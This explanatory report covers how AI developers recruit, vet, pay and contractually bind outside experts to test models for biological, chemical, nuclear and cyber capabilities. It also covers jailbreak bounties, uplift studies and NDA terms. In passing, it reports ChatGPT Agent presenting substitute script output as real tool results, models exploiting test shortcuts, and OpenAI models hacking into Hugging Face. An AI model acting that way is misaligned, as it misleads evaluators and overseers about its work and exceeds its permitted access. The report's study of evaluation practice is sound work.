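# Recruiting outside experts to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and what deters them

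## Why do AI developers need outside experts to test for dangerous capabilities?

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI developers test whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Such tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm.

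Developers run many of these tests with their own staff. For the rest, they recruit individual scientists or turn to outside evaluator organisations such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested that model, reports more than 400 external testers and experts and over 5,000 hours of red teaming. Only part of that work concerned biological weapons; the totals also cover violent attack planning and attempts to hijack the model through text hidden in web pages. Outside testing depends on qualified people agreeing to take part, and whether they agree depends partly on what the work involves.

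### What the experts do

Red teaming means probing a model as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses in its safeguards. In one campaign for GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. They had ten days, worked about 380 hours in total and filed 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, but said its monitoring software would have blocked all three.

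A subject-matter expert (SME) is someone with professional knowledge of the field being tested, such as virology or nuclear engineering. In SME probing, experts try realistic tasks from their field on a model and rate how much it helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes these experts, who report on what the model can do, usually through a survey, from red teamers, who attack particular safeguards. A probing exercise can take as little as an afternoon. Developers often give the experts a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The public version would refuse many of the experts' questions, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past it.

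Early projects took longer. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts needed some of that time to learn how to converse with the model and jailbreak it.

An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with a model and without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set out the minimum design. One group works with ordinary tools such as web search, another works with the model as well, and the model also attempts the task alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. The result is a ratio:

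U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people score zero without the model and succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given them an ability they completely lacked.

Experts design the tasks for these studies, write the marking schemes, and sometimes take the test themselves. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI wrote its questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. OpenAI then randomly assigned experts and novices to answer them with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Such an experiment may take a participant only hours, but it can take the organisers months to plan, run and analyse, according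 to Vaccaro and colleagues.

Outside experts also write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that a developer can put to one model after another. For a benchmark named TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had personally used, altering several steps of any that came from a publication. From each procedure they made three questions about a run that had gone wrong. Independent experts reviewed the set, which covered 52 procedures, and 12 other PhD scientists took the test to provide a human score for comparison. The test is hard, with the 80th-percentile expert scoring 36.4%. OpenAI did not report how long the writing took. It was still using the questions in 2026 to test a model named GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

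### What a developer's own staff cannot supply

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on the company's practice as of November 2024, gives four purposes for bringing in outsiders: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding knowledge of a particular field, and getting an independent assessment. An in-house team can do much of the discovering and stress-testing, and the paper recommends internal red teams for early work and for cases where legal or intellectual-property concerns rule outsiders out. But a company can hardly employ a biologist for every organism and technique that a test might involve, and its own employees can't provide an independent assessment.

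Much of the specialist knowledge is unwritten, so it is hard to get without outside experts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific built around this kind of knowledge. To answer some of the questions, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others concern faults that only someone who has tried the procedure would recognise. A software engineer could not write such questions, or mark the answers without a key.

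Marking the model's answers is the larger difficulty. Anthropic noted in 2023 that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming paragraph may be useless. A lay reader cannot tell a fluent set of instructions with one fatal mistake from a set that works. SecureBio's testers met a similar problem when they asked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and runs code, to use a piece of biological design software. The agent could not install the software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results from the tool. Someone who did not know what the tool's output should look like might well have recorded a success.

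The opposite error is also possible. Experts from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the same system could help design new biological threats. They found that it could summarise the published literature effectively, but they saw no significant gain over existing resources in designing something new and feasible. They needed to know the literature already to make that judgement.

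Outside experts also make the results easier to trust, because a developer has an obvious interest in clearing its own product. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest", and OpenAI has since described outside assessment as a protection against confirming its own beliefs. Outside testers are more independent than an internal team, but not fully independent, since the developer picks them, offers them payment and has them sign non-disclosure agreements that limit what they may reveal.

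The white paper also lists as a limitation that people need to know more to judge correctly how risky an output is as models become more capable. This problem has grown more pressing since 2024. A graduate student could catch a weak model's mistakes, but SecureBio has since reported a pre-release model that outscored every human expert on its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions written by experts. Automation helps somewhat. For one set of long-answer biology questions, OpenAI had a model grade the answers and checked its grading against a trusted biosecurity expert. But this procedure still requires an expert, who must know more each time the models improve.

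### The expert panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI used SME probing to test ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025. The company invited seven experts with professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity, and gave each of them a helpful-only version for three to five hours. They tried their own biological scenarios from start to finish. Some tasks required the system to operate software or fetch data. In others, the expert asked it about a laboratory procedure or described a failed experiment.

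Afterwards each expert filled in a survey. They scored how well the system had completed the tasks, assessed it overall, compared it with other models and resources they knew, and estimated how much it would help users at different skill levels. The estimate for novices mattered most, because OpenAI switches on extra safeguards when a model reaches "High" biological capability, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

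The experts put the average success rate at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They found the system close to the level of a subject-matter expert on the consultation tasks. It did worse when it had to operate tools, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement and might do days of reading in minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skills. The system also got details wrong, and the experts thought these errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They worried about a resourceful novice who would keep going despite such setbacks.

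This evidence is limited. Seven experts took part for three to five hours each, or 21 to 35 hours in total. There was no comparison group, and no novices took part, so the conclusion about novices is an expert's guess. The score of 7.7 comes from tasks in which a specialist asked the questions and could notice when an answer was wrong.

OpenAI ran a separate test with novices, who were contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. After at least a day of getting used to ChatGPT Agent, they took two 60-minute quizzes, one with only search engines and one with the system. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% with only search engines and 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent. On the other, the scores were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and found none. This does not contradict the panel's findings, because the novices used a version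 with its safeguards switched on, while the experts used the helpful-only version. The two exercises leave open how far a novice would get with an unrestricted system.

OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met that threshold. It listed seven kinds of biological evidence, including the panel.

Less is public about the testing of GPT-5, which was released a month later. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had run the same sort of panel for both models and shared the exercise in both system cards, but the GPT-5 card gives no panel size, hours or scores. The card does include SecureBio's own testing, which found the helpful-only GPT-5 broadly similar in capability to the helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

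### Why nobody can test biology from end to end

In cybersecurity, a developer can test a complete attack. OpenAI gives a model a goal and a login key on a cyber range, an imitation computer network with weaknesses built in, and counts how often the model reaches the secret data. ChatGPT Agent never reached it unless the testers supplied part of the solution. That result is long out of date (in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face), but the method still shows whether an attack succeeds on the range, so specialists don't have to estimate that. They do have to build the network and say how closely it resembles a real target.

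Dangerous capabilities are harder to test for in biology than in cybersecurity. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, that nobody can run a test in which someone actually builds a bioweapon. Even a study showing that a model can help a person make an influenza virus is often impossible or inadvisable for safety reasons. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in the same report that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

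Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task, and they want researchers to show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before relying on it. Few such experiments have taken place in a physical laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot that compared people using both ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using only the internet, but it was too small to give statistically significant results.

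In a later, more informative trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, novices attempted three laboratory tasks, all necessary for constructing a virus. Of those with a model and the internet, 5% completed all three, compared with 7% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model could have changed the average novice's success rate to anywhere from 0.69 to 2.4 times the rate without it. There were also signs of higher completion rates on individual tasks among novices with the model. In computer-based tests, by contrast, Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, found that non-experts with AI assistance outperformed trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks.

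So a high score on a computer-based test may mean little in the laboratory, and a developer with a release date cannot wait months for a laboratory trial of every model. Instead, it asks experts to estimate the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Their opinion therefore carries more weight in biology than in cybersecurity, where a test on a cyber range can contradict it within days. But experts can still be wrong. Active Site reported that its result surprised many experts, who had expected the model to help more. If most specialists share a mistaken expectation, a panel of seven will probably share it too.

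## How are the experts found, vetted and paid?

A developer can invite experts it already knows of, publish an open call, hire an organisation that employs them, offer a prize, or have specialists write test questions. Before recruiting, it has to decide which risks to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's own staff usually make that decision because they see a new model's early results before anyone else. For GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, so they needed scientists and security specialists. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they cared more about misinformation and bias.

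### Personal invitation

OpenAI recruited its GPT-4 red team by contacting people directly. In August 2022, seven months before releasing the model, it began approaching researchers and professionals in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and nine other fields. More than 50 experts took part. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had chosen them for their earlier research or experience in the areas it wanted to test, and mentioned no other checks.

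Paul Röttger was a PhD student at the Oxford Internet Institute, working on AI that detects online hate speech, when OpenAI approached him in autumn 2022, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. His task was to get GPT-4 to produce harmful text, such as a recruitment message for al-Qaeda, and to report what worked so that OpenAI could fix it.

The clearest account of the terms is *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the team's members. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. The interviewees included professors, lawyers, security researchers and a community-college writing teacher, so the rate isn't specific to weapons experts. One interviewee, Andrew White, a chemical engineering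 professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made.

Personal invitation suits this work because the developer can judge candidates before telling them anything. A scientist's publications show what they know, and colleagues can say whether they are discreet. An open call brings in strangers, whom the developer has to check from scratch.

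### The open call of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI published its first open call for experts, to join the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. It wanted a standing pool of experts to draw on throughout a model's development, instead of selecting new people before each major release. It invited applications from anywhere in the world and listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, biology, physics, cybersecurity, anthropology, finance and child safety. The list, which OpenAI said was incomplete, did not include virology or nuclear engineering.

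Among other things, OpenAI looked for people with demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also favoured people from under-represented groups and a range of countries, and people who spoke more than one language. The rule on conflicts of interest is hard to apply strictly, because the people who know most about AI and biology are likely to be working in that area themselves. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage in research or business.

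OpenAI promised to pay members for each project they joined, but did not publish the rate, and told them they would work under a non-disclosure agreement. Members could agree their hours with OpenAI, which suggested these might total only 5 to 10 a year and said even five would be valuable. Membership did not guarantee any work, because OpenAI chose people from the pool to suit each project.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but nearly three years later its page still lists them as closed. The company has kept recruiting by other means, and had 400 testers and experts for GPT-5. Its later public calls for help with biology have been narrower, offering prizes to people who can break a model's safeguards.

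### Hiring an organisation

A developer can also turn to a firm or non-profit that already has experts on its staff or knows how to recruit them. SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and Signature Science have worked on OpenAI's biological testing. For GPT-4o, OpenAI also used Haize Labs, a red-teaming company. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid for the work, though he also said that AI developers need an outside tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest".

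With this arrangement the organisation can vet and pay the experts itself, and the developer may never deal with them individually. The experts may also be less visible, since a contractor's employee might appear only under the firm's name, whereas OpenAI printed the names of individual red teamers in the *GPT-4o System Card*.

### Recruitment for Amazon's 2026 uplift study

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study and describes in unusual detail how its novices and experts were recruited. Amazon ran the study with a contractor, Nemesys Insights, and published it in July 2026. Novices wrote plans from the viewpoint of a fictional attacker or smuggler, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which writers had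 used the model.

The organisers looked for novices through professors and other specialists they knew, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. They invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Registrants filled in a survey about their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliations, coursework and experience with language models, and the organisers checked each person by hand. They wanted people with a little relevant knowledge. Biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have completed a major or minor in the life sciences. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

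This process yielded 527 usable "red teams", about a quarter of the number who registered and 7.5% of the number invited. Gupta and colleagues elsewhere refer to 527 participants, so a team may have been a single person. All were non-experts, so the figures can't show how many scientists would agree to test a model.

The 5,000 or so people who never registered should not be counted as refusals either, because many people ignore mailing-list messages and others had probably studied too much science to qualify. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many of the later losses were people who failed the checks, people who dropped out or unusable plans.

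Each participant attended a six-hour session. About a third came back for another four hours to revise their first plan with the model's help. The organisers gave the model a false name so that participants would not know which company had made it. Anyone who objected to helping a particular developer would have had little chance to act on it, unless the recruiters had named the company earlier.

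The organisers found the experts through a similar network. They recruited 46 technical experts, 11 or 12 for each type of weapon, and 32 operational experts, who judged matters such as whether the security forces would stop the plot. Gupta and colleagues put the total at 67 people, probably because most of the radiological experts also served as nuclear experts.

A technical expert had to meet one of three conditions:

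- a PhD in the relevant field, finished or at an advanced stage
- specific expertise in CBRN weapons
- for the radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor

Operational experts could qualify with a PhD on the tactics of terrorists or organised criminals, or with a substantial record of peer-reviewed work on the subject. They could also qualify through long service, typically 10 years or more, in the military, intelligence or law enforcement.

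At least four experts graded each of the novices' roughly 700 plans, which makes about 2,800 sets of scores, or more than 40 per expert. Gupta and colleagues do not mention pay when they describe how they recruited either group, but they say that using human experts on this scale is expensive. They suggest that AI systems could do a first round of grading for experts to check.

The experts' scores were materially better only for the radiological plans. Amazon then added safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the study's limits when they retested it.

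### Prizes for jailbreaks

In a bounty programme, the developer sets a challenge and pays only the people who succeed. In OpenAI's biology bounties, the challenge is to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a fixed set without setting off its moderation system.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 with ten questions for ChatGPT Agent. In August, the company began taking applications for its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers by using several prompts. According to *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI wanted researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so a skilled jailbreaker could qualify without knowing any biology. Bounties can reveal weaknesses in safeguards,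 but biologists are still needed to judge the answers.

In April 2026, OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to test GPT-5.5. It also reviewed new applications, which were open from 23 April to 22 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer all five questions with one prompt, and smaller sums at the company's discretion for partial success. OpenAI did not explain how it had vetted the people on its list.

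In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the bounty into an ongoing private programme, covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubling the top prize to $50,000. Researchers can now apply at any time with a short form that asks for their name, affiliation and experience. They must already have a ChatGPT account and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty don't have to apply again.

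OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to oversee this process and asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The specialist will review applications, invite known experts and make the final assessment of biological risk before anyone receives an award. OpenAI says it runs background checks on applicants for staff jobs like this one. It mentions no such checks in its 2026 bounty announcements, though it may do more vetting than it has published.

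In November, Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI had raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws in its software to nearly $172,000, more than three times the biology prize. The company was also planning a security sprint with outside researchers. People with a background in security could try for either reward, and the larger one may draw some of them away from biology.

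### Writing questions for a benchmark

Experts can also contribute test questions without testing a model themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, drew on 57 virologists for its 322 multiple-choice questions. Many came from practical problems the virologists had encountered in their own experiments. The organisers also wanted questions that were hard to answer with a web search, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results in AI Frontiers.

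To get human scores, the organisers had experts answer questions in their own specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed. A narrow speciality therefore needs at least two willing experts, one to write a question and another to answer it. AI Frontiers does not report how the organisers selected the virologists, what they paid them or how long the work took.

Work on a benchmark continues after its first release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that a second version of the test, with 279 questions, came out in July 2026. SecureBio also has a related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about laboratory work with organisms that infect people. Expert biologists answered sets of questions tailored to their own specialities, and their median score was below 31%. When specialists score this low in their own fields, the organisers need enough of them to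 tell a hard question from a faulty one.

Writing test questions may appeal to experts who would rather not handle dangerous material. The Virology Capabilities Test covers methods that someone could misuse, but it leaves out explicitly hazardous content. Question writers also don't have to spend hours persuading a model to describe a weapon.

### How good is the pay?

The $100 an hour that GPT-4 testers reported is the most useful figure available. It would be best compared with what virologists or weapons specialists charge for other consulting work, but reliable figures for that are hard to find. A rougher comparison is OpenAI's advert for a biosafety specialist, which offers a salary of $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity. Excluding equity, that is $76 to $154 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours.

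The testers' rate is towards the lower end of that range. But an employee also gets equity and usually benefits such as paid holidays, while an independent expert has to cover time off and insurance out of the fee. The comparison is also uneven because the fee dates from 2022 and 2023, and the advert is more recent. On this evidence, $100 an hour was decent pay for a PhD student and modest for a senior CBRN specialist.

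The total fee was also small, at $1,000 to $4,000. Few established professors would rearrange their work for that amount, so many of the GPT-4 testers presumably had other motives, such as curiosity or concern about the risks. Some may have valued early access more than the fee.

A bounty can pay more than hourly work, but the payment is much less certain. Someone who spends 100 hours on a jailbreak would need a 20% chance of winning $50,000 to average $100 an hour, or a 40% chance under the earlier prize of $25,000. At $100 an hour, the 380 hours that OpenAI's 19 biology PhDs spent attacking GPT-5 would have cost $38,000, less than the current $50,000 prize for one universal jailbreak.

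There is little evidence that low or uncertain pay has led experts to refuse, though it is a plausible reason to decline, especially for people who could earn more elsewhere. Murgia interviewed only people who had accepted, and she reports no complaints about the money. Raising fees would make testing harder for small developers. Ahmad and colleagues write that external red teaming already takes a lot of time and money, and warn that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale.

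### Who gets left out

OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its recruiting had skewed the red team. Because it chose people for their research or experience, it favoured those with a lot of higher education or time in industry. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought its selection had probably influenced how testers interpreted particular risks and probed the model's politics and values, and had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

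The people Murgia interviewed were mostly based in the United States and Europe, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, which a red team working only in English could not have discovered.

The effect of this skew on tests of weapons knowledge is harder to judge. A virus behaves the same way wherever someone grows it, but how easily a person can buy equipment, or avoid attention while using it, depends on where they live. A panel of American and British experts may misjudge this for other countries.

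There are still good reasons to recruit through personal networks. Testers may see dangerous information and unreleased models, and a trusted colleague's recommendation is quick evidence that someone will handle them responsibly. OpenAI tried to recruit more widely for its Red Teaming Network by giving priority to applicants from a range of countries and promising to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. For the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI relied partly on people it already trusted. Others could apply, but a form that asks for an affiliation probably favours applicants from well-known institutions.

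This kind of selection can favor people who have been chosen before. Someone who tests one model gains experience with unreleased systems and becomes known to the developer, which makes another invitation more likely. A scientist without that experience or contact may never get a first invitation.

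## What do the experts sign, and what may they say afterwards?

Outside experts usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before a developer shows them an unreleased model. These contracts are hard to study, partly because their terms may be confidential. But in November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who assess models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, so an individual expert's contract may differ.

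### What OpenAI's contracts cover

The excerpts seem to come from at least two contracts. Some passages cover a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI, while another sets different rules for a "Researcher". An expert who signed the supplier contract might lack the rights that the researcher contract grants.

Confidential information under the supplier contract includes anything the expert learns about OpenAI's business, finances, products or research while doing the work, as well as the terms of the contract. It also includes the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means whatever the expert produces for OpenAI. A virologist's assessment of a model would therefore be confidential even though she wrote it.

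The outputs of "Non-Public Models" are also confidential. OpenAI defines these as models, including particular versions and snapshots, that it has not released to the general public by the expert's proposed publication date. Experts often test early or helpful-only versions that the public never gets, so releasing the finished model would not clearly free them to discuss the version they tested.

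The definition excludes what the expert already knew, what is public through no fault of hers, and what she properly learns from someone else, so she can still use that information. OpenAI couldn't stop a virologist from teaching a laboratory method just because she had asked its model about it.

The supplier contract also lets experts use their work product for research, teaching and academic publication, on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not reveal confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure". The published passages give no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing.

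The researcher contract is looser. Researchers must keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI shares it with them. Trade secrets, which are commercially valuable because competitors don't know them, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can also publish non-commercial work based on a model's public version without asking for approval.

The researcher contract also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires. But researchers must try to limit what they disclose, seek confidential treatment for it, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

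### What could a virologist say?

Suppose a virologist is testing a helpful-only version of an unreleased OpenAI model. She describes a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, and the model finds a mistake that few specialists would notice. She reports this to OpenAI but comes to believe the company will release the model without adequate safeguards.

She probably can't tell her university. The excerpts contain no exception for an employer. The supplier contract would also stop her from showing the contract itself to the university's lawyers, so they would need to read it before she signed. This might be different if the university had signed the contract itself, but the excerpts don't settle that, or whether she could consult her own lawyer.

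She needs OpenAI's approval to send the result to a journal before the model is released. After release, the researcher contract, at least, would let her repeat the experiment on the public version and publish those results, but that version would probably refuse to answer her question. Two years after the test, the same contract would also let her publish the original finding, unless OpenAI could show that it was still a trade secret. The passages from the supplier contract have no time limit.

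The researcher contract and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) differ on whether an expert may warn a regulator. The contract allows disclosures that the law requires, but a voluntary warning isn't one. The policy covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI" as well as employees. Under it, she may report a concern to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if she does so in good faith. The authorities include Congress and any agency that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports, but it is less clear whether they include a government body that only studies models. The published contract passages don't mention the policy, so a cautious expert might not know that it applies to her.

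Before release, she needs written approval to take the finding to the press, and OpenAI's policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct. After release, she could show a journalist what the public version does, as any user could, but she still couldn't describe what she saw during the test.

### How do other developers compare?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on safety and publishes their answers to a survey. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The survey asks what outside evaluators may publish and whether the developer keeps records of their tests. The table below uses each company's most recent available answer. xAI did not reply in 2026, so its answers come from the winter 2025 edition.

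| Developer | What may testers publish? | Does the developer keep their prompts and the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Tests of the released model freely; pre-release results only with approval | Not if testers ask for zero retention and it is technically feasible |
| Anthropic (2026; records, 2025) | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction | No |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | It reported only its own summaries, over which it has the final say | No, though testers share some by agreement |
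| xAI (2025) | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction | No |
| Z.ai (2025) | Their findings after release, without approval | No |
| Meta (2026) | No published answer | No published answer |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most permissive stated terms, but they covered tests of "general safety issues" by a body under a Chinese ministry. By 2026, Z.ai was reporting no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Google DeepMind chose neither of the survey options that would allow testers to publish, though this doesn't prove that it forbids them to.

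OpenAI's position has hardly changed since July 2025, when it told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results were under an NDA and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. In 2026 it added that some findings stay internal because the evaluators prefer it, and gave government testing as an example.

The companies reported all of this themselves, in answer to questions about evaluator organisations. Developers may set stricter terms for an individual scientist they pay for an afternoon's work.

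### Working for rivals and reuse as training data

None of the passages OpenAI has published requires experts to work only for OpenAI. The survey also suggests that testing organisations do not normally work for just one developer. OpenAI and Meta both named SecureBio as a tester, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all named Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

The passages don't forbid experts to help build a competing model either. But a supplier can use confidential information only to work for OpenAI, apart from the research and teaching uses described above. A biologist therefore couldn't give a rival the outputs of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the condition against commercial use would probably stop her from selling the rival a set of questions she had written for OpenAI.

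It is less clear whether OpenAI may train models on an expert's answers. Under the supplier contract, either the expert "retains" the right to use her work for research or OpenAI "licenses" that right back to her. A licence back would make sense only if OpenAI held the rights, and nothing in the passages forbids OpenAI from training on the work. OpenAI also says it uses red teaming partly to gather data for new evaluations, so it expects to reuse some of what testers produce.

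Rules on data retention give experts limited protection. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This covers what a virologist types into a model during a test, but perhaps not a written assessment she hands over afterwards.

Outsiders can't easily check what happens to experts' assessments. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project on openness in AI, lists OpenAI's main sources of new human-generated data as undisclosed. There is no sign in these documents that OpenAI trains on the assessments, but an expert who objected would need a promise in her own contract that it won't.

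### The case for confidentiality

Some findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. If the virologist published her exchange with the model, she might teach readers how to fix the same experiment. The UK AI Security Institute has noted that being open about test methods can conflict with making dangerous capabilities harder to reproduce.

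Confidentiality also lets developers share more with testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given the UK institute details of its monitoring system and its unpublished policy on biological content, which helped the testers look for weaknesses. A company would be reluctant to share such information if the tester could publish it, and attackers could use it too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepts much of this argument. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) wrote that it was very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures of sensitive intellectual property.

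OpenAI says that it also reviews publications for factual accuracy. Test results can mislead, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives METR's work on GPT-5.4 as an example. The results first suggested that the model could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

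But METR's own estimate already included that correction. A developer can point out an error without being able to block publication, so accuracy is a weak reason for requiring approval. Withholding hazardous information and protecting trade secrets are stronger reasons, but they justify removing particular details, not whole conclusions.

### The case against it

The terms are a poor fit for academic careers, which depend on publishing. An expert may get only a modest fee and a result she can't put in a paper. Even if OpenAI would approve the paper, she can't know that when she decides whether to take part. This probably matters more to a PhD student than to a professor with many publications.

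The more serious objection is that a developer can veto a warning about its own product. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

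METR had a similar experience with GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR said it had redacted details of a checklist of safety assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

These assurances are useful evidence, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, including the passage about the review. If a developer blocked a finding, the public might never hear of it. METR is also well known and could embarrass a developer by withdrawing, which an individual virologist could hardly do.

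Such terms plausibly put experts off, but documented refusals are hard to find. OpenAI says METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, but the reasons OpenAI gave were limited capacity and a longer project already under way between the two. Some experts do accept confidentiality, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman.

### Publication rights and limits on redaction

One remedy is to agree before testing that the developer can't veto the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that large developers will sometimes accept this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that didn't need their approval. As a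 courtesy, it showed them a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving its disclosures. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Experts who hope to be invited back have a similar reason to soften their criticism.

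This arrangement has not replaced the older one. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later again needed OpenAI's approval. A right to publish helps only with questions the tester is allowed to investigate. When Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

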